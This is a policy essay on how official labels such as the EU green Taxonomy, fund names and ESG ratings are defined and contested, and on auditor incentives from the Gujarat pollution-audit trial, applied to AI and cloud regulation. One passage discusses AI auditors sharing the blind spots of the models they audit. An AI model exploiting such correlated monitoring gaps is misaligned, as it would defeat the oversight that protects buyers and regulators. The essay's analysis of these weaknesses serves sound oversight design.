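Austria sued the Commission in October 2022, with Luxembourg's support. Nine governments, including those of France, Poland, Romania and Finland, supported the Commission. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, dismissed the case on 10 September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), a summary of the judgment, explains that the Commission was entitled to find that renewables could not yet meet demand continuously and reliably. The court also held that the Commission could include gas as part of a gradual reduction in emissions that took account of security of supply. The Commission did not have to require more protection for nuclear power than existing safety law does, or count the effects of uranium mining.

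The judges did not decide that the Platform was wrong. On nuclear power, for example, they asked whether the Commission had made an obvious error, a test that leaves the Commission wide discretion to make a decision most advisers opposed. Austria decided in November 2025 to appeal to the Court of Justice, according to Brussels Signal's *Austria appeals to EU’s top court to drop ‘sustainable’ label* (2025). It argues that the General Court applied the wrong standard of review, that the Commission broke procedural rules, and that a question this fundamental belonged to the legislature, according to Vienna.at's *Gas and Nuclear Power Classified as Sustainable*.

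The renewable energy industry also objected to the ruling. In *EU Court ruling on Taxonomy sets dangerous precedent for sustainable finance* (2025), the renewable producers' federation EREF called it a serious blow to the framework's credibility. EREF's members compete with gas and nuclear plants for the same green investment, so they have a commercial interest in a strict list.

The French manufacturer Dassault Aviation has had more success in court than Austria. In 2023 the Commission excluded business jets from the aircraft that could count as "transitional", because they emit far more CO2 per passenger than other transport. Dassault sued, and the General Court annulled the exclusion on 24 June 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *EU green taxonomy* (2026), the main reasons were that the Commission had used a measure that the Taxonomy Regulation does not provide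 for and that concerns flying aircraft rather than making them, and that it had ignored the jets' ability to use sustainable fuel. Dassault could sue because the exclusion forced it to report its jets as falling outside the Taxonomy, which might affect its access to funding. The business aviation association EBAA intervened on Dassault's side (EBAA, 2026).

The evidence of company influence is complete in this case. Dassault asked for a specific change and got it, which loosened the definition. But it won by persuading judges in public that the Commission had misapplied the law, which is very different from regulatory capture.

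### Fund rules that became labels

The disclosure regulation has applied since March 2021. Article 8 covers funds that promote environmental or social characteristics, and Article 9 covers funds whose objective is sustainable investment. Lawmakers meant these articles to determine how much a manager had to disclose, and set no minimum share of green assets for Article 8. Managers decided for themselves which article applied, and began to sell "Article 8" funds as light green and "Article 9" funds as dark green. Many investors read the numbers as grades. By the end of 2022, Article 8 and Article 9 funds together held more than half of the money in EU funds.

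The Commission said in 2021 that an Article 9 fund should hold only sustainable investments, apart from cash and hedging. More detailed reporting rules were due in January 2023, and managers who had applied the article loosely now risked accusations of misleading investors. In the last three months of 2022, they moved 307 funds from Article 9 to Article 8, according to the fund data company Morningstar. Those funds held about €175 billion, or about 40% of all Article 9 assets. Amundi, Europe's largest fund manager, moved nearly all of its €45 billion in Article 9 assets.

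Most of these funds kept the same investments when they lost their dark green status. In April 2023 the Commission clarified that managers could largely decide for themselves what counted as a sustainable investment, and some funds regained the status. The episode is weak evidence of who distorted the definition, because the label was barely defined and got its meaning from the managers' marketing.

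### The 80% rule for fund names

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial supervisors, regulated the terms more directly. Under its 2024 guidelines, a fund with a term such as "ESG" (environmental, social and governance) or "sustainable" in its name must use at least 80% of its investments to meet the characteristics or objectives it advertises. The rule applied to new funds from November 2024 and to existing ones from May 2025.

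Funds with environmental or sustainability terms in their names must also exclude certain companies, including those that earn at least 10% of their revenue from oil, or at least half from electricity that emits more than 100 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour. A fund called "sustainable" could therefore be barred from buying shares in a power company that owns mostly gas plants, even if the Taxonomy treats those plants as green.

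ESMA changed its plans after consulting the industry. Its 2022 proposal would have required funds with "sustainable" in their names to put at least half of their assets into sustainable investments, as defined in the disclosure regulation. Under the final text, they need only invest "meaningfully" in such assets. Fund managers had a sound reason for opposing the 50% test, although dropping it looks like dilution. Each manager interpreted "sustainable investment" differently, so the percentage would have meant little. ESMA also added the exclusions, which are easier to check and which many funds failed.

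Managers could sell the excluded shares or change the fund's name. Morningstar estimated that 335 sustainable funds in Europe changed their names in the first quarter of 2025, and that 116 of them dropped ESG terms. BlackRock's "iShares MSCI World ESG Screened" fund, for example, became "iShares MSCI World Screened". A renamed fund may hold the same shares as before, but buyers no longer see a claim that the fund could not support.

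### Three formal categories

On 20 November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the improvised labels with official ones. Regulation Tomorrow's *Council agrees position on simpler transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026) describes the proposal's aims as fixing the regulation's shortcomings and cutting administrative burdens. The Council agreed its position in June 2026, Parliament's economic committee voted in September, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on 19 November. Parliament and the Council still have to adopt it formally.

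The three categories are "Sustainable", "Transition" and "ESG Basics", according to Investment Week's *‘Clear categorisation system’ hailed as EU agrees on provisional SFDR changes* (2026). "Transition" is for investments in companies or projects with a credible path away from unsustainable activities, and "ESG Basics" is for funds that take ESG criteria into account but do not qualify for the other two categories. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek* reports that at least 70% of a fund's investments must match its strategy, and that each category excludes harmful sectors. This threshold is ten points below the one ESMA sets for fund names. Britain's financial regulator already uses 70% for its own fund labels, so pressure from fund managers is not the only possible explanation for the figure.

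Most of the argument was about "Transition". Eurosif (2026), an association for sustainable finance, criticised the committee's text because companies expanding their fossil fuel business could still qualify. To qualify, they would have to put at least 20% of their capital spending into activities that meet the Taxonomy, spend more on those than on fossil fuel expansion, and plan to cut their emissions. An oil company that invests €10 billion a year, including €2 billion in qualifying wind farms and €1.5 billion in new oil fields, could pass the committee's two spending tests. If it put €3 billion into new oil fields, it would fail the second test, which the governments' version did not include.

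The title of EUbusiness' *EU governments bow to fossil fuel interests in sustainable finance rulebook* (2026) gives the critics' view of that version. The governments' text was kinder to oil and gas companies than the committee's, but this alone does not show that the companies wrote it, especially since governments had pressed for gas for their own reasons in the earlier dispute. The earlier decision also affects the new one, because a company's spending on a gas plant that meets the 2022 criteria counts towards its 20%.

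### Why ESG ratings disagree

Many funds use ESG ratings to help choose companies. Each rating is a single score that a private agency calculates from dozens of indicators. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six agencies: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at above 0.9.

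To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories, such as water use and labour practices. They then estimated the weight each agency gave each category, and divided the disagreement into three parts.

- **Measurement, 56%:** the agencies assess the same thing differently. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from employees.
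- **Scope, 38%:** the agencies include different things. One may count political lobbying and another may ignore it.
- **Weight, 6%:** the agencies attach different importance to the same things.

"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" describes a "rater effect", in which an agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others. This suggests that analysts' overall view of a firm influences its individual scores.

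These results are directly relevant to the Commission's sovereignty score, although people argued mostly about its weights. In the invented tender example, moving five points of weight from supply chain to law lowered bidder A's score by half a point and raised bidder B's by two and a half. If the weights stay the same but one official gives A 60% of the supply-chain points and another gives it 80%, the second official's score for A is four points higher. Two officials could easily differ that much over what counts as an important dependency on a foreign supplier.

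The percentages do not carry over, because the ESG agencies designed their methods separately. A single official framework fixes scope and weights for everyone, which leaves measurement as the main source of disagreement. The rater effect could also appear in a tender if officials think of a bidder as "the American one" while marking its environmental record. The Commission could test for both by having two teams mark the same bids independently and publishing how much their marks differed.

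Agreement between the teams would still not prove that the score measured sovereignty. Berg (2025) points out in the research summary *Aggregate Confusion* that ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, so credit rating agencies can learn from their mistakes. For sovereignty, the nearest equivalent to a default is a foreign government cutting off a service, which happens too rarely to calibrate a score. Trustworthiness is harder still to score because it combines qualities such as accuracy, fairness and privacy, and a system can improve on one while getting worse on another.

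Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) opposed forcing all ESG rating agencies to use one method, because it would fix an imperfect measure in place, encourage firms to manipulate it and remove the incentive to improve it. They also found a useful signal in the noisy ratings when they studied stock returns, so disagreement between agencies doesn't make their scores worthless. Unlike an investor, a public buyer has to rank bids by one published method, but it can still publish the marks for each objective beside the total.

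### Applying this to AI

The Taxonomy's critics could show exactly what the Commission had changed because the old limit, the new limit and the Platform's objection were all public. Changes are much harder to show in AI rules that rely on words such as "acceptable" or "sufficiently representative". But the usefulness of a numerical limit depends on what it measures, as the difference between life-cycle and direct emissions shows. A law might cap the gap between ethnic groups at 2% in hiring software's final decisions but not apply to an earlier automatic filter that removes far more applicants from one group. A useful limit would have to cover the whole process.

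Disclosure rules for AI could also turn into labels. A developer could truthfully advertise that it complies with SB 53, California's AI safety law, and customers might take this to mean that the state had found its model safe. ESMA's solution was to restrict the use of the word "sustainable", and CISPE wants something similar for "sovereign" at the lower cloud levels. Legislators could restrict such words before companies build their marketing on the looser meaning.

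An amber category would have let the Commission recognise gas without calling it green, and the graded cloud levels already offer something similar. But the dispute over "Transition" suggests that companies will fight over the minimum requirements for the middle grade, such as level 2 in the cloud proposal.

After the Dassault judgment, a cloud company that loses business because of the ban on foreign control could also try a similar lawsuit, and the Commission would need reasons grounded in the law itself to defend the ban. People who think a definition is too loose have had less success in court. In 2023 the General Court rejected a case that a member of the European Parliament had brought against the gas and nuclear act, because he had no right to sue. In March 2026 campaign groups lost their challenge to the green label for bioenergy (Reuters, *Court upholds EU Commission green finance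 label for bioenergy*, 2026). Three or four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a vendor can usually base a lawsuit on lost sales, while a member of the public has to find some other ground.

State ownership also complicates the cloud disputes. The French state owns roughly a quarter of Orange and of Thales, and the German state owns a similar share of Deutsche Telekom, directly and through its development bank. All three companies stood to gain from a stricter European definition of "sovereign". Finding no letter from Orange to the French government would not rule out the company's influence, because the government has representatives on Orange's board.

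## Who pays the auditor, and other safeguards that have been tested

An official definition protects buyers only if somebody checks honestly whether a product meets it. The company being audited chooses and pays its auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, for the audits that Illinois will require, and for the upper levels of the proposed cloud law. There seems to be no controlled trial of any other arrangement for AI audits, but economists have run one for factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

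### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants and report to the plant and the state regulator. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. An honest audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, but plants paid about 24,000 (roughly $500), so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

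Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
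- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

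Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants audited under the old rules, to check the auditors' reports. For particulates (soot and dust from the boilers), the auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, and the re-checks found 59%. The auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but the re-checks found only 19% there. The auditors seem to have reported numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

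Across all pollutants, the new rules cut the share of readings that were false passes from about 29% to roughly 5%. Attracting more honest firms can't fully explain the drop, because some firms worked for plants under both sets of rules at the same time and reported far fewer passes at the plants that had not hired them.

The plants also became cleaner, though this result is less impressive. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the rise in the share of readings within the legal limits. The estimate falls to 0.11 if the readings from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group are capped. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports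 a 28% reduction in "air and water pollutants", which overstates the evidence on air. J-PAL is a research network that Duflo co-founded.

The dirtiest plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported their pollution accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants that polluted at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded it by less than 50%. Accurate audits changed what plants did because the regulator was prepared to punish the worst polluters.

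### Which part of the package worked

The trial does not show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. The best clue is that reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, while it stayed flat at the other plants. But this compares one year with the next, and something else may have changed at the same time.

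The researchers think that the parts depend on one another. Auditors who are paid more can still invent readings if nobody re-checks their work. Re-checks are less effective if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in customers. Auditors who are assigned at random but set their own fee could demand payment for a good report. On this reasoning, a government that copied only one part should expect false passes to fall by much less than 80%.

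India has copied random assignment more readily than the rest of the package. Gujarat adopted it across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any choice, and J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed cost. National rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but they leave fees to later guidelines. Another clause mentions audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under audit. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If the guidelines let companies negotiate fees, the national system will lack fixed fees, which probably mattered.

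The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The researchers estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Cars, factories and credit ratings

Other trades show a similar pattern, though the evidence is mostly correlational. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations. Stations with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Banning contingent fees, which depend on the result, would not remove the incentive to be lenient, because leniency brings customers back.

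Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid and when the same individual had audited the factory before. The second finding supports rotating auditors, but false reports continued in Gujarat despite a three-year limit on a firm's time at a plant, because the plant also chose the next firm. Rotation also has a drawback. Less experienced and less trained teams found fewer violations, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business.

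Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studies a change in who paid them. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors and gave the same bonds lower ratings. When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis later found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Moody's had also misjudged the housing market, so that figure doesn't show how much of the failure was due to issuers paying for ratings.

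A good reputation can also give auditors a reason to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged more even under Gujarat's old system. They also think markets with a few large audit firms give better incentives, though recent US experience suggests these incentives are not enough without supervision.

### The cloud proposal beside the Gujarat design

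Article 20 of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act deals with the auditor's conflict of interest mainly through prohibitions, while the Gujarat trial removed the auditor's reason to please the client.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, trial | Cloud proposal, levels 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Plant | Random draw | Provider |
| Who pays | Plant | Central pool | Provider |
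| Fee | Negotiated | Fixed, later with accuracy bonus | Negotiated, but may not depend on the result |
| Limit on long relationships | Three years in a row | New assignment by lot | No second audit within ten years, but yearly reviews allowed |
| Check on the auditor | Mostly a formality | 20% of readings re-measured | Authority examines the auditor's evidence |

The proposal is stricter than Gujarat's old rules. The provider would have to give the national authority all the evidence it gave the auditor, and the authority would have to assess it before recognising the service. This should catch an auditor who ignored an unfavourable document, but is less likely to catch one who accepted a false document, because the authority would be reading the same document.

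The ban on contingent fees and the ten-year rule cover only an auditor's dealings with one provider. An auditor can still build a reputation for leniency among other providers, as the inspection stations apparently did among drivers. Parliament and the Council could fix this without making taxpayers pay for the audits. Each provider would pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and the national authority would draw the provider's auditor by lot from an approved list. Providers would still undergo audits "at their own expense", as the text requires. The authority could then have a second auditor repeat a fifth of the tests.

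Providers could reasonably object that a random draw might assign them an auditor who does not understand their systems or who also works for a competitor, so they would need a right to refuse on stated grounds. They could use this right to reject every strict auditor unless the authority judged the grounds and published how often each provider refused. A flat fee would be too high for a small host or too low for a hyperscaler, so the fee would have to depend on the size of the service.

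### Limits on copying the design for AI

Re-checks were straightforward in Gujarat because everyone accepted the same measure, such as 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre. Much of a cloud audit is also straightforward to re-check, since a second auditor can visit the data centre or check who holds the encryption keys. Re-checking the gap between ethnic groups in the hiring software's rejection rates is harder but still possible. If the vendor's auditor reports a gap of 2% and a second team finds 5% using the same test applications, one of them has made a mistake or cheated.

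Many other qualities of AI have no agreed measure to repeat, so nobody could fairly tie an auditor's pay to accuracy. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing integrated AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. Over 66% were concepts or proposals, so the review is better evidence about research than about commercial practice.

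Another obstacle is that few organisations can test the most advanced models, whereas 42 audit firms worked in the trial's sample in its first year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold shares if they disclose them, because a complete ban might leave too few qualified people. Choosing at random from three or four firms would also give little protection, since a vendor could build ties with all of them through other contracts. The paper therefore recommends restricting non-audit services and requiring a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

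Auditors increasingly use AI, which creates a problem that did not arise in Gujarat. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an AI auditor built on the same underlying model as the system it examines is likely to share its blind spots. Suppose the system and the auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5% do. Paying auditors fairly from a public pool would not fix this, so the rules would also have to require auditors to disclose which model they use.

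Finally, somebody has to act on the auditor's report. No regulator enforces process certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, so if an honest auditor withholds one, the vendor loses only some sales.

### Control of the name

Honest auditors do not help if a company can invent a label that needs no audit. Since 27 September 2026, an EU directive on green claims to consumers has banned sustainability labels unless a public authority established them or they rest on a certification scheme. A body independent of both the scheme owner and the trader must monitor compliance with the scheme. The directive also bans general claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the trader can show recognised excellent environmental performance. A 2020 study for the Commission found about 53% of 150 environmental claims vague, misleading or unfounded.

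The rule is too new to have a track record. The longer experience with organic food suggests that controlling a word can keep its minimum conditions clear for decades, although it does not stop fraud. ESMA's rules on fund names made hundreds of funds change their names. The directive does not affect most vendors of "sovereign" or "safe" AI, because it concerns environmental and social characteristics and applies to marketing aimed at consumers. If a similar rule covered cloud services, CISPE would probably have to drop its unaudited "Declared" badge.

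Such a rule costs honest small companies money, since they must buy a certificate or drop the claim. A separate EU proposal would have required companies to have green claims verified before using them. It stalled in June 2025, when the Commission said it intended to withdraw the text, citing the burden on very small firms. Larger vendors can get around a protected word in other ways. They can found their own scheme with easy criteria and hire an independent body to check compliance, since the directive only requires the scheme owner to consult experts and interested parties. They can also switch to a word that nobody has defined. If "trustworthy" required a certificate, some companies would advertise "responsible" AI instead.

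### Action against false claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising without an AI-specific law. In September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. In December 2024 it acted against IntelliVision for claiming, without adequate evidence, that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias. In April 2025 it settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text.

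These cases worked because the companies had made testable claims. A vendor that calls its model "responsible" gives the FTC far less to disprove, and a vague safety framework under SB 53 is hard to enforce for the same reason. An official definition would make enforcement easier if it contained something measurable.

Enforcement places little burden on honest companies, which need only keep evidence for what they advertise. The burden falls on buyers, who may rely on a false claim for years before an agency investigates, and on the agency, which has to prove each case. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and neither IntelliVision nor Workado had to pay anything. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, and cited the Trump administration's AI Action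 Plan. That case was about what customers might do with the product, so it does not show that the FTC has stopped pursuing false claims. But a vendor with good political connections has a reason to wait for a friendlier commission.

### A record of who proposed what

Disclosure works earlier, while officials and committees are still writing the definition. In 2013 the volunteer project LobbyPlag compared amendments to the EU's data-protection law with lobbying papers and found that members of the European Parliament had copied passages from companies and trade associations word for word. The volunteers needed leaked or published papers to make the comparison. Since June 2024 German ministries have had to state in the notes to a bill whether lobbyists contributed substantially to its content, but each ministry decides what counts as substantial.

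The United States has a longer record with a related duty. Since 1993, federal agencies have had to identify the changes they make to major draft rules at the suggestion of the White House office that reviews them. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 12 reviewed rules and found that ten had changed during the review. The agencies generally met the disclosure requirements, but did not always attribute changes clearly and disagreed about which were substantive. The duty covers requests from one government office, so it is only indirect evidence about companies.

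International standards committees already collect comments on a form that lists the country, the clause, the proposed wording and the committee's response. With very little extra work, JTC 21 could add the expert's employer, and the client if the expert is a consultant, and publish the completed forms. Experts would probably be less candid, because they may hesitate to admit a weakness in their employer's product if competitors can read the comment. The committee could keep those technical details confidential and publish only the proposed wording and its source.

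Vendors could get around the log by making requests over dinner or by passing their text to a trade association, a friendly government or a university they fund. The log would still help people spot identical wording from supposedly separate sources. Campaigners noticed the overlap between Google's and Microsoft's papers on the EU code that way.

### Scheduled review

A fixed date for reopening a definition is useful when products change faster than laws. The 18-month reviews in the proposed cloud act cover only the criteria for the four levels. The Commission would evaluate the whole law after four years and every five years after that, so it would review the criteria at least twice before it had to report on whether the law was working.

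A review's evidence matters as much as its date. Several of the proposal's performance indicators track European providers' share of cloud revenue and data-centre capacity, which stricter ownership rules would probably raise even if public data became no safer. A review would be more informative if the Commission first published how often re-checks had contradicted the auditors and how many services had lost recognition.

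Each review also takes up officials' time and favours the groups with the most staff. A hyperscaler can send the same specialists every 18 months, while a consumer group may be able to send someone only once. Vendors can hold back technical data until just before the deadline, when officials have little time to check it. Longer intervals between reviews would reduce the burden but leave outdated criteria in force for longer.

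The 2013 change to the organic rules showed that what happens when reviewers cannot agree also matters. An AI law could specify that exemptions lapse and protections continue whenever a review ends without a decision.
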